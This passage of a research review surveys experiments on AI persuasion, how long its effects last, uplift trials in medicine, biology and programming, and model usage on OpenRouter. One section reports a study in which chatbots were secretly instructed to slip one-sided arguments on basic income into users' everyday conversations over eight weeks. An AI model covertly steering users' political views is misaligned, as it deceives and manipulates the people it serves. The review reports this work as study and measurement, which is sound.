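A second pair of experiments tested more models and more kinds of behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

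In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, with 9,950, they raised it by 19.7 points. The second experiment's four models had broadly similar effects on signing, although GPT-4.1 was older and less capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

Effects were smaller where people had to give up more. In the first experiment, the share of a cash bonus that people donated rose by 4.9 percentage points. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, but the conversations added only 2.3 clicks. That increase depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

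Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instructions, for a total of 15 conditions. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across these conditions. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

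### What 15 conditions can show

The correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies has a 95% interval from about −0.60 to 0.79. Both intervals include moderately strong correlations, so these results can't establish that opinion change and signing are unrelated.

Noise also moves the measured correlation towards zero, as errors in supervisors' ratings do in studies of job performance. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so its signing rate could be off by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, an error that may be as large as the real differences between conditions. If the effects on opinion had a reliability of 0.9 and the effects on signing had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.40 (0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5)).

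But noise probably isn't the whole explanation. In the first experiment, the effects on opinion had a correlation of 0.87 with how much people said they had learned, so 15 conditions were enough to reveal a strong relation. The effects on signing had a correlation of −0.15 with self-reported learning.

The comparison of instructions is better evidence because it combines many more people. In the first experiment, telling a model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mix of other instructions. The effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, giving information was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it ranked last of the eight strategies for signatures.

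The least effective strategy raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, and the most effective, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7. A campaign that chose its strategy by opinion change would have lost up to 7.5 points, about a third of the best result. It would have gained far more from having a conversation with any of the strategies than from choosing the best one.

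Earlier research on persuasion points the other way. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) covers 317 studies that compared two versions of a message. The relative effectiveness of the versions was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This is much more evidence than 23 conditions, though it may not apply to long conversations with AI models. Both findings could be right if opinion change predicts behaviour well for most messages but poorly when the choice is between giving facts and urging people to act.

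Changing people's minds can still change what they do, even when the correlation between conditions is weak. In the health experiments pooled in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, interventions that changed attitudes also changed behaviour, by 0.38 standard deviations on average. Behaviour usually changes less than attitudes or intentions do. In the 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a shift of 0.66 standard deviations in intentions led to a shift of 0.36 in behaviour.

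### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish persuading people, which changes what they think, from mobilising them, which gets people who already agree to act. Suppose a campaign talks to 1,000 people, of whom 400 already support its petition, including 100 who would have signed anyway. If the conversations get another 150 supporters to sign, signing rises by 15 percentage points without changing anyone's opinion. If they instead persuade 150 of the other 600, but none of them signs because they don't want to give an email address, support rises by 15 points. The campaign would then look more effective in an opinion survey than in the first case, even though it gained no extra signatures.

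Hackenburg and colleagues found a pattern like this in the petition experiments. The effects on opinion came mostly from people who had not already supported the petition, and the effects on signing came mostly from people who had. Supporters had less room to move up the opinion scale, but a check suggested that this did not explain the difference.

So persuasion tests that measure only opinions may miss the people AI could influence most easily. A model might score badly on such a test because its audience already agrees, yet still persuade many of them to sign a petition. Conversely, the fact-heavy style that worked so well in the British opinion experiments may be the wrong one for a campaign trying to get its own supporters to turn out.

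Trials of neutral voting-advice chatbots also suggest that information alone has little effect on votes. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 young, unaffiliated voters. A chatbot raised participants' knowledge of party positions on issues that mattered to them by about 13 percentage points, but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot called BallotBot before the state's 2024 referendums. It helped them answer detailed questions about the proposals, but had no clear effect on whether they reported voting or which side they chose. Neither chatbot was meant to persuade anyone, so these trials don't show what a partisan one could do.

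### How long the effects last

An election can come months after a conversation, so a campaign also needs to know how much of the effect will last. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, surveyed people again five weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 people who had talked to an AI or human persuader five to ten months earlier.

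| Persuader | Time since conversation or video | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 0.36 points (5-point scale) | 0.21 points | 57% |
| A teacher, on video | 5 weeks | 0.35 points (5-point scale) | 0.20 points | 56% |
| Several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points (0–100 scale) | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points (0–100 scale) | 0.4 points | 5% |

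AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so a small effect probably did last. The human persuaders' remaining effect was 0.4 points and could easily be zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

The loss seems to slow over time. If opinions had kept drifting back at the rate in the five-week study, less than 1% of the effect would have remained after ten months. The two studies differ in country, topic and model, so the comparison is rough.

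The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the charity experiment, when Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 bonus and the same choice. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. That range allows for a difference of a few pence but excludes one as large as the original 14.7. The fading may matter little to a charity, which keeps the first donation, but it is a bigger problem for a campaign that changes minds in June for a vote in November.

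Repeating the message might make the effect last longer, but this is very hard to test. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They calculate that detecting a cumulative effect of repeated exposure to partisan media would require an unrealistic number of participants.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

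A company that runs a popular chatbot could easily tell it to slip arguments into everyday conversations again and again, and users might never notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and an app. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the service before the experiment began.

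For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of those with the ordinary chatbot also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues counted anyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as voting for it. The eight weeks of covert arguing moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more precise index of three questions, the covert arguing had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36, about ten times as large.

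In a separate test, the two models that ran the covert chatbot were persuasive when used openly. One conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had the same capability scores in both settings, so those scores could not have predicted the difference between the open and covert results.

Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60%.

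To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share who received one. The instructions raised that share by 51 percentage points, so the calculation is

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone who never received an argument.

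Survey timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. People answered straight after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert argument. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was twice as large, at 0.14 standard deviations. However, Velez and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the people in it were not a random group.

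The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. This fits the finding that AI persuades by saying more. A company that wanted more influence would therefore face a tradeoff, because longer and more frequent arguments are easier to notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

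A determined company could probably shift opinions by more than 1 point. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a developer could train a model to persuade, and people who have used a chatbot for years may trust it more. In other ways, the experiment made persuasion easier than usual, because few people have firm views on basic income and most users hardly ever discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting during one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections.

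### When reach outweighs skill

The total effect of a persuasion campaign is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average effect on each. Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that reach usually determines the total because it varies much more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. In the British experiments, even frontier AI was less than three times as persuasive as random laypeople.

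Suppose one group holds long AI conversations that move people by 12.9 points each, and another sends a short message that moves people by half a point.

| Campaign | People reached | Average shift | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long AI conversation | 1,000 | 12.9 points | 12,900 points |
| Short message | 500,000 | 0.5 points | 250,000 points |

The short message has about 19 times the total effect of the conversations. Each conversation has 25.8 times the effect of one message (12.9 / 0.5), so the conversations have the larger total effect only if the message reaches fewer than 25,800 people. Even if the message fades to just 0.8% of its original effect, its total is still larger than that of the conversations once their effect falls to 1.9 points, for a total of 1,900.

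In practice, long conversations are hard to arrange. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign would have to show the advertisement to about 113,000 people to get 1,000 conversations. A shift of 12.9 points among the people who talked to the chatbot would average 0.11 points across everyone who saw the advertisement. A plain message that produced a half-point shift, shown to the same 113,000 people, would have more than four times the total effect.

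Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that chatbots are cheaper than video advertisements, at $48 to $74 per additional vote compared with $100. This estimate depends heavily on their assumption that, when survey results are carried over to real life, a chatbot keeps its full effect and a video keeps only 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the experts' median guess of 14%, an additional vote would cost about $7 by video, far less than by chatbot.

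Covert persuasion worries people despite its small effect because a chatbot that people already use does not need to advertise for an audience. Röttger and colleagues argued that a slight slant could add up over millions of conversations. If 10 million people used a chatbot like the one in the covert experiment, a shift of 1 percentage point would change 100,000 votes. But a larger audience also multiplies the uncertainty. With an interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points, the true figure could be anything from 160,000 votes against the chatbot's slant to 370,000 in favor of it.

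Skill matters more when the audience is fixed. A charity with 1,000 people waiting to chat would do much better with the AI that raised 21 pence per person than with the canvassers who raised 7. Skill also matters more when a few people make a decision, such as a planning committee or a foundation's trustees, because reaching more people would not add votes. The experiments on members of the public did not test persuasion of such groups, where the stakes are higher and listeners have time to check what they hear.

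## What people achieve with a high-scoring model

Persuasion experiments measure how much a model can change people's opinions. People also ask models for help with their own tasks, such as understanding a symptom or fixing a program. In these cases, a model has influence only if people do better with it than they would have otherwise. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve without it, or with a weaker tool.

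### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers give everyone the same kind of task and decide at random who may use AI. The others form the comparison group. The researchers then measure the same outcome in both groups:

uplift = average outcome with AI − average outcome without AI

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If the most motivated programmers are the first to adopt an AI assistant, its users will finish more work than other programmers even if the assistant doesn't help them.

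The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. The same model can produce a large uplift over people working with no tools and none over people using a search engine. Without a comparison group, researchers have to guess what would have happened without the model. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. It treats the estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

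Uplift is the score people get with the model minus the score they get without it, so the model's own score is not part of the formula. Suppose a model alone answers 95% of questions correctly and people alone answer 40%. The uplift would be 55 points if people gave the model every question in full and copied its answers. It would be zero if they ignored the model, and negative if using it led them to change right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

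Most trials measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it, because researchers normally keep people who hardly use the AI in the AI group. If they dropped those people, the group would no longer be random, and people who give up on AI may also be worse (or better) at the task.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

In February 2026, a team led by University of Oxford researchers published a trial of medical chatbots. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the team randomly assigned almost 1,300 volunteers to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3) or another method, usually a search engine. Each volunteer read a description of a medical problem, then had to name the likely condition and decide what to do about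 it. The researchers also gave the scenarios, which covered ten conditions, directly to the models.

| Outcome | Models alone | People with a chatbot | People without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the condition | 95% | under 35% | over 40% |
| Chose the right action | 56% | about 44% | about the same |

In the trial, people with a chatbot were more than 5 points worse at naming the condition than people without one, a statistically significant difference. They were also no better at deciding where to seek care, according to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a family doctor who co-authored the trial.

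A buyer who looked only at the models' 95% score for naming conditions would have expected a large benefit. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped, because the models already named nearly every condition when given the full description. Their 56% score for judging urgency was a better reason for caution, because a patient's safety depends most on that judgement and the models often got it wrong even with complete information.

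### Where the information was lost

About half of the mistakes seem to have come from what people typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out their location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people had the same scenario, a stroke caused by bleeding into the space around the brain, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and got advice from GPT-4o to seek emergency care. The other called it a terrible headache, and got a reply suggesting it was a migraine and recommending rest in a dark room. A doctor would probably have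 asked how the pain began.

Information was also lost between the chatbots' replies and people's final answers. The chatbots often named the right condition, but people did not always notice or remember it. Science News also reports that some people ignored correct diagnoses.

Two moderate losses are enough to explain the overall result. Suppose incomplete descriptions cut the model's 95% success rate to 60% of that level, and people then pick up 60% of the correct diagnoses they see. About 34% of people (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6) would name the condition. Both 60% figures are invented, but they show how a model that is nearly always right when given a complete description can leave people no better off than a search engine does.

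The volunteers described someone else's illness from a page of text. A person in real pain may notice more or be too frightened to type much, so the loss could be smaller or larger in real life.

### Whether exams and simulated patients predicted the result

Language models pass medical licensing exams with ease, according to the trial's co-author, but the exams did not predict what people achieved with them in the trial. An exam question already describes the problem completely, so it skips the stage of describing the problem, where people in the trial lost much of the information.

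The same thing happens with non-medical questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by talking to one of two models. The models' accuracy on their own did not predict how accurate people were when using them, and the two accuracies differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

Testing with simulated patients, played by another AI model, does not reliably solve this problem. Models do very well in such conversations and then badly with people, as the co-author writes in Gavi. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks and suggests a reason. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, which could change how often the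 agent succeeded. A simulated patient with the same habits would not reproduce the half of the problem that comes from missing details.

Simulated users match real people better when researchers base them on real conversations. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of their data, and the correlation between its accuracy and real people's accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. This method still requires an experiment with people first.

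### Chatbots that ask questions first

The models in the Oxford-led trial are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times, whose article The Star reprinted, that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. That should help with missing details, but the timing of the question also matters.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models in July 2026 on four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply recommended home treatment before the patient had answered any questions. Several of these replies also included questions, but a patient who feels ill may stop reading before reaching them. When the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first, the number fell from 9 to 0.

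The instruction did not make the models ask the right questions. In one case, a vomiting patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and only one did with it. The test ran twelve combinations once each, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a larger test, found a similar problem. When the correct next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies from 11 models did so, even after prompting.

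Google has tried making the AI conduct the whole interview. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of a fitness app to five agents. One let the user lead, as most chatbots do. The other four kept asking about symptoms before they gave a diagnosis, and were about 28% more accurate on average. They did roughly as well whether they worked through a doctor's standard list of questions or chose their own.

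Overall, the agents' list of five possible conditions included the correct diagnosis for 77.7% of the people who later reported what a doctor had told them. This figure is not comparable with the 35% in the Oxford-led trial, because Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list rather than the user's conclusion, and the user still has to choose from the list. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show uplift.

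*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. People who prepared for a doctor's appointment with a structured agent more often felt ready and knew what to ask than people who used an ordinary chatbot. The comparison isolates the effect of the conversation's design, although feeling ready is very different from getting better care.

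So newer systems have probably narrowed the part of the gap that comes from missing details, at least when the AI leads the interview. The part that comes from people overlooking or rejecting a correct answer has had much less attention.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that a model could help untrained people do dangerous biological work, and results on written tests support this concern. A leading 2025 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical problems in their field. Laboratory work also requires steady hands, the ability to use unfamiliar machines and weeks of patience, which written tests don't measure.

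*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

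The main outcome was finishing a sequence of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group finished it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter.

The trial had too few successes to settle whether AI helps in the laboratory. When planning it, Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three. This is a reason for caution about concluding either that AI is useless in laboratory work or that it is dangerous there.

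Other results favour AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant when all participants were included. It also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

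Hong and colleagues suggest that models that beat experts on tests helped so little because experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The models also made mistakes, particularly in choosing materials. Refusals were probably not the main obstacle, because the trial used versions without the developers' usual safety filters.

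AI use within the AI group ranged from almost none to constant, but heavier users were not significantly more successful on the one task with enough successes to analyse. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos can show hand movements that are difficult to describe in words.

### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices models of the same generation, but the problems could be solved entirely on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

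That is above the upper end of the range for a typical laboratory task, so physical work probably reduces the benefit. The comparison is rough because a ratio depends on the starting success rate. More than half of the internet group succeeded at one of the laboratory tasks, so no group could have tripled that rate.

The novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, they scored 42%, compared with 61% for a model alone. They did better on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. A few participants had found some of its questions online, which may have helped.

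Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. The trial was also small. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the longer programming tasks.

On one of the eight benchmarks, AI made no clear difference. People scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Both groups had the research paper the task was based on. Much of AI's usual benefit may come from finding the right source, so it would add little for people who already have one. But Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result doesn't reliably test that explanation.

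### Programmers who believed they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an early-2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 expert programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Leading models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, without any help.

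The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The economists and machine-learning experts surveyed had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The programmers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. If they had known when it would slow them down, they could have worked without it, so the slowdown partly reflects poor judgement about when to use it.

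Earlier experiments found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Such a task needs no knowledge of an existing project, and models were probably trained on many similar programs. Other studies counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise both even when no more work gets done, because it tends to write longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having programmers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

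### What changed after early 2025

These results are now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

Neither estimate alone rules out zero effect. But if the early and late results for the original group were independent, a change as large as the one from 19% slower to 18% faster would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. That probability is approximate because the early figure covers all 16 programmers.

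METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, only one of the remaining six benefits, and the measured saving is about 8%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people another reason to avoid slow work.

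A programmer's refusal to work without AI is only weak evidence that AI makes them faster, since the first group liked AI while it was slowing them down. Surveys have the same problem. Respondents to one by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in March 2025, though it measured speed rather than value, and in different people. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other subgroup.

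### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

The gap between coding scores and faster work comes partly from how benchmarks check code. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests, but in a real project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect taste or mood. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

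Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores. Some rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the fault.

A higher score did not always mean more acceptable code. Claude Opus 4 passed the automated tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional passing solutions were poorly written. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Some evidence suggests that approval rates rise more slowly than benchmark scores, but that evidence disappears when the comparison includes only the best models of their time.

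METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. OpenAI points out that a project's tests may also reject valid changes because they were written to check one particular solution. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found only one case.

The share of acceptable code matters a great deal to a programmer who has to check it. Let c be the time it takes to instruct the AI and check its work, w the time to write the code by hand, and p the chance that the AI's version is good enough. If the programmer starts again by hand after every failure, the average time with AI is c + (1 − p)w. AI saves time only if

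p > c / w

If instructing an AI and checking its code take 15 minutes, someone who would need an hour to write the code saves time on average when more than 25% of the AI's attempts are acceptable. An expert who could write it in 20 minutes saves time only when more than 75% are. This calculation assumes people discard flawed attempts, though they often repair them instead. Still, it shows how the same model could help a newcomer and slow down an expert, and how a modest rise in the share of acceptable attempts could turn the expert's loss into a gain.

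### Skill, feedback and physical work

| Trial | Users | How they could tell if the AI was wrong | Physical work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scenarios | General public | Hardly at all | No | Worse at naming conditions |
| Laboratory biology | Novices | The experiment failed, often days later | Yes | No clear difference |
| Computer-based biology | Novices | By checking sources and other models | No | Much more accurate |
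| Programming, early 2025 | Experts | By reading and running the code | No | Slower |

Unskilled people have more to gain from AI, but a lack of skill does not guarantee improvement. The novices who solved biology problems on a computer got only about 5% right without AI. The volunteers in the medical trial also had plenty of room to improve, but did not. They had to work out which details mattered, while the biology novices could give the model a complete question.

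Users' own ability still seems to matter when they have AI. In the laboratory trial, scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success on one task about as strongly with AI (odds ratio 1.84) as without it (1.95), though only the result without AI was statistically significant.

Feedback helps people judge the tool as well as its answers. Over eight weeks of failed experiments, the novices in the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The programmers quickly found out whether their code worked, but never found out how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they could correct the model's mistakes and still be wrong about its effect on their speed.

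The four trials differ in too many ways to show how much each of these features matters. They also mainly compared AI with no AI, so they measure whether a high-scoring model helps, not whether a higher-scoring one helps more. The closest thing to a test of that comes from the ten programmers who took part in both of METR's experiments, but they had different tools and more practice the second time. A better test would randomly assign people to an older or newer model, with the same tools and tasks. Because nobody would have to work without AI, it might not drive away the most enthusiastic users.

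## Use and impact in the wider world

Researchers decide which model people use in a trial, but in ordinary life people choose their own or a company chooses for them, and price and habit affect the choice along with quality. Usage data can show whether the highest-scoring models still reach the most people.

### What a simple comparison of scores and usage misses

Some of the best public data on usage come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to models from nearly every major developer. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. Tokens are the fragments of text that companies count to measure and bill usage.

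The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated analysis, compared the general index scores of 26 models with their usage in the 30 days to 1 November 2026. The rank correlation was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored below the median. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest but ranked fifth in usage, and GPT-6 Astra scored second highest but ranked 20th.

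However, 26 models are too few to rule out a relation. The scores run from 17.4 to 58.4, and within the 95% interval for the trend, the top scorer could have anywhere from a seventeenth to five times the bottom scorer's usage. Adjusting for price raises the upper limit to almost 150 times.

The choice of models also hides part of any relation between capability and usage. Ten of the 36 models that had scores are missing because they never reached OpenRouter's daily top 50 by usage. A weak model can reach that list only if it has some other attraction, such as a low price. Suppose there are four models, one for each combination of capable or weak and cheap or expensive, and a model gets one point of popularity for being capable and one for being cheap. The capable models average 1.5 points and the weak ones 0.5. If an analyst includes only models with at least one point, the weak, expensive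 model drops out, the weak average rises to 1, and the gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.5.

### Scores and usage at the same price

A much larger study found a strong relation. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter data on 261 models from February 2024 to May 2026. A simplified form of their equation is

ln(s / s₀) = θk − λ ln p + other terms

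where s is a model's share of all tokens, k is its capability and p is its price. The comparison share, s₀, belongs to free versions and models without scores. The other terms adjust for the developer, the week, and features such as speed. Capability comes from benchmark results and is measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly how much the average model in use improved in a year.

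The estimate for θ is 2.74, so each extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a model's share by about 15 (e^2.74). The estimate for λ is 0.69, so halving the price raises the share by about 60%. When the researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of their own measure, θ changed by no more than 11%.

More capable models usually cost more, which helps explain why the relation between capability and usage may not show up in a simple comparison. A model that is one standard deviation more capable but ten times as expensive would have only about three times the usage. Zhang and colleagues warn that 0.69 may be too low an estimate of λ, which measures how strongly usage falls as price rises, because expensive models may have advantages that aren't recorded in the data. If λ were 1.2, the higher price would cancel the entire usage gain from greater capability.

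Simple comparisons understate the effect of price for the same reason. In *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. For models of equal capability, the estimate of 0.69 implies about 7.5% more usage for the same price difference.

The figure of 15 probably reflects more than ability. Models on sale in the same week include old ones, and the main estimate doesn't adjust for age, so some buyers may have switched to a model because it was new. Others may have picked one because it led a ranking.

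But the estimate passed a demanding test. If buyers care about capability and rivals keep improving, a model that stays the same should lose share at a predictable rate, θ(1 − s)g, where g is how fast the models in use improve. In programming, θ is about 3.0 and g about 1.04 standard deviations a year, which implies a loss of about 6% a week. The measured loss was about 8%. Zhang and colleagues repeated this for twelve uses, measuring losses only on leading models released after the end of the data used to estimate θ. The predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.74. The clear exception was translation, where models did not lose share.

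### Different uses and a narrower range

Capability mattered far more for some uses than others. The table shows how many times larger a model's share becomes with each extra standard deviation of capability. The first column of figures covers a period when OpenRouter listed every model for each use. The second adds data from a later period, when OpenRouter listed only the 50 largest.

| Use | Every model listed, to May 2025 | All data, to October 2026 |
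|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21 | 7 |
| Role-play | 9 | 1.9 |
| Technology | 8 | 2.8 |
| Trivia | 1.7 | 1.0 |

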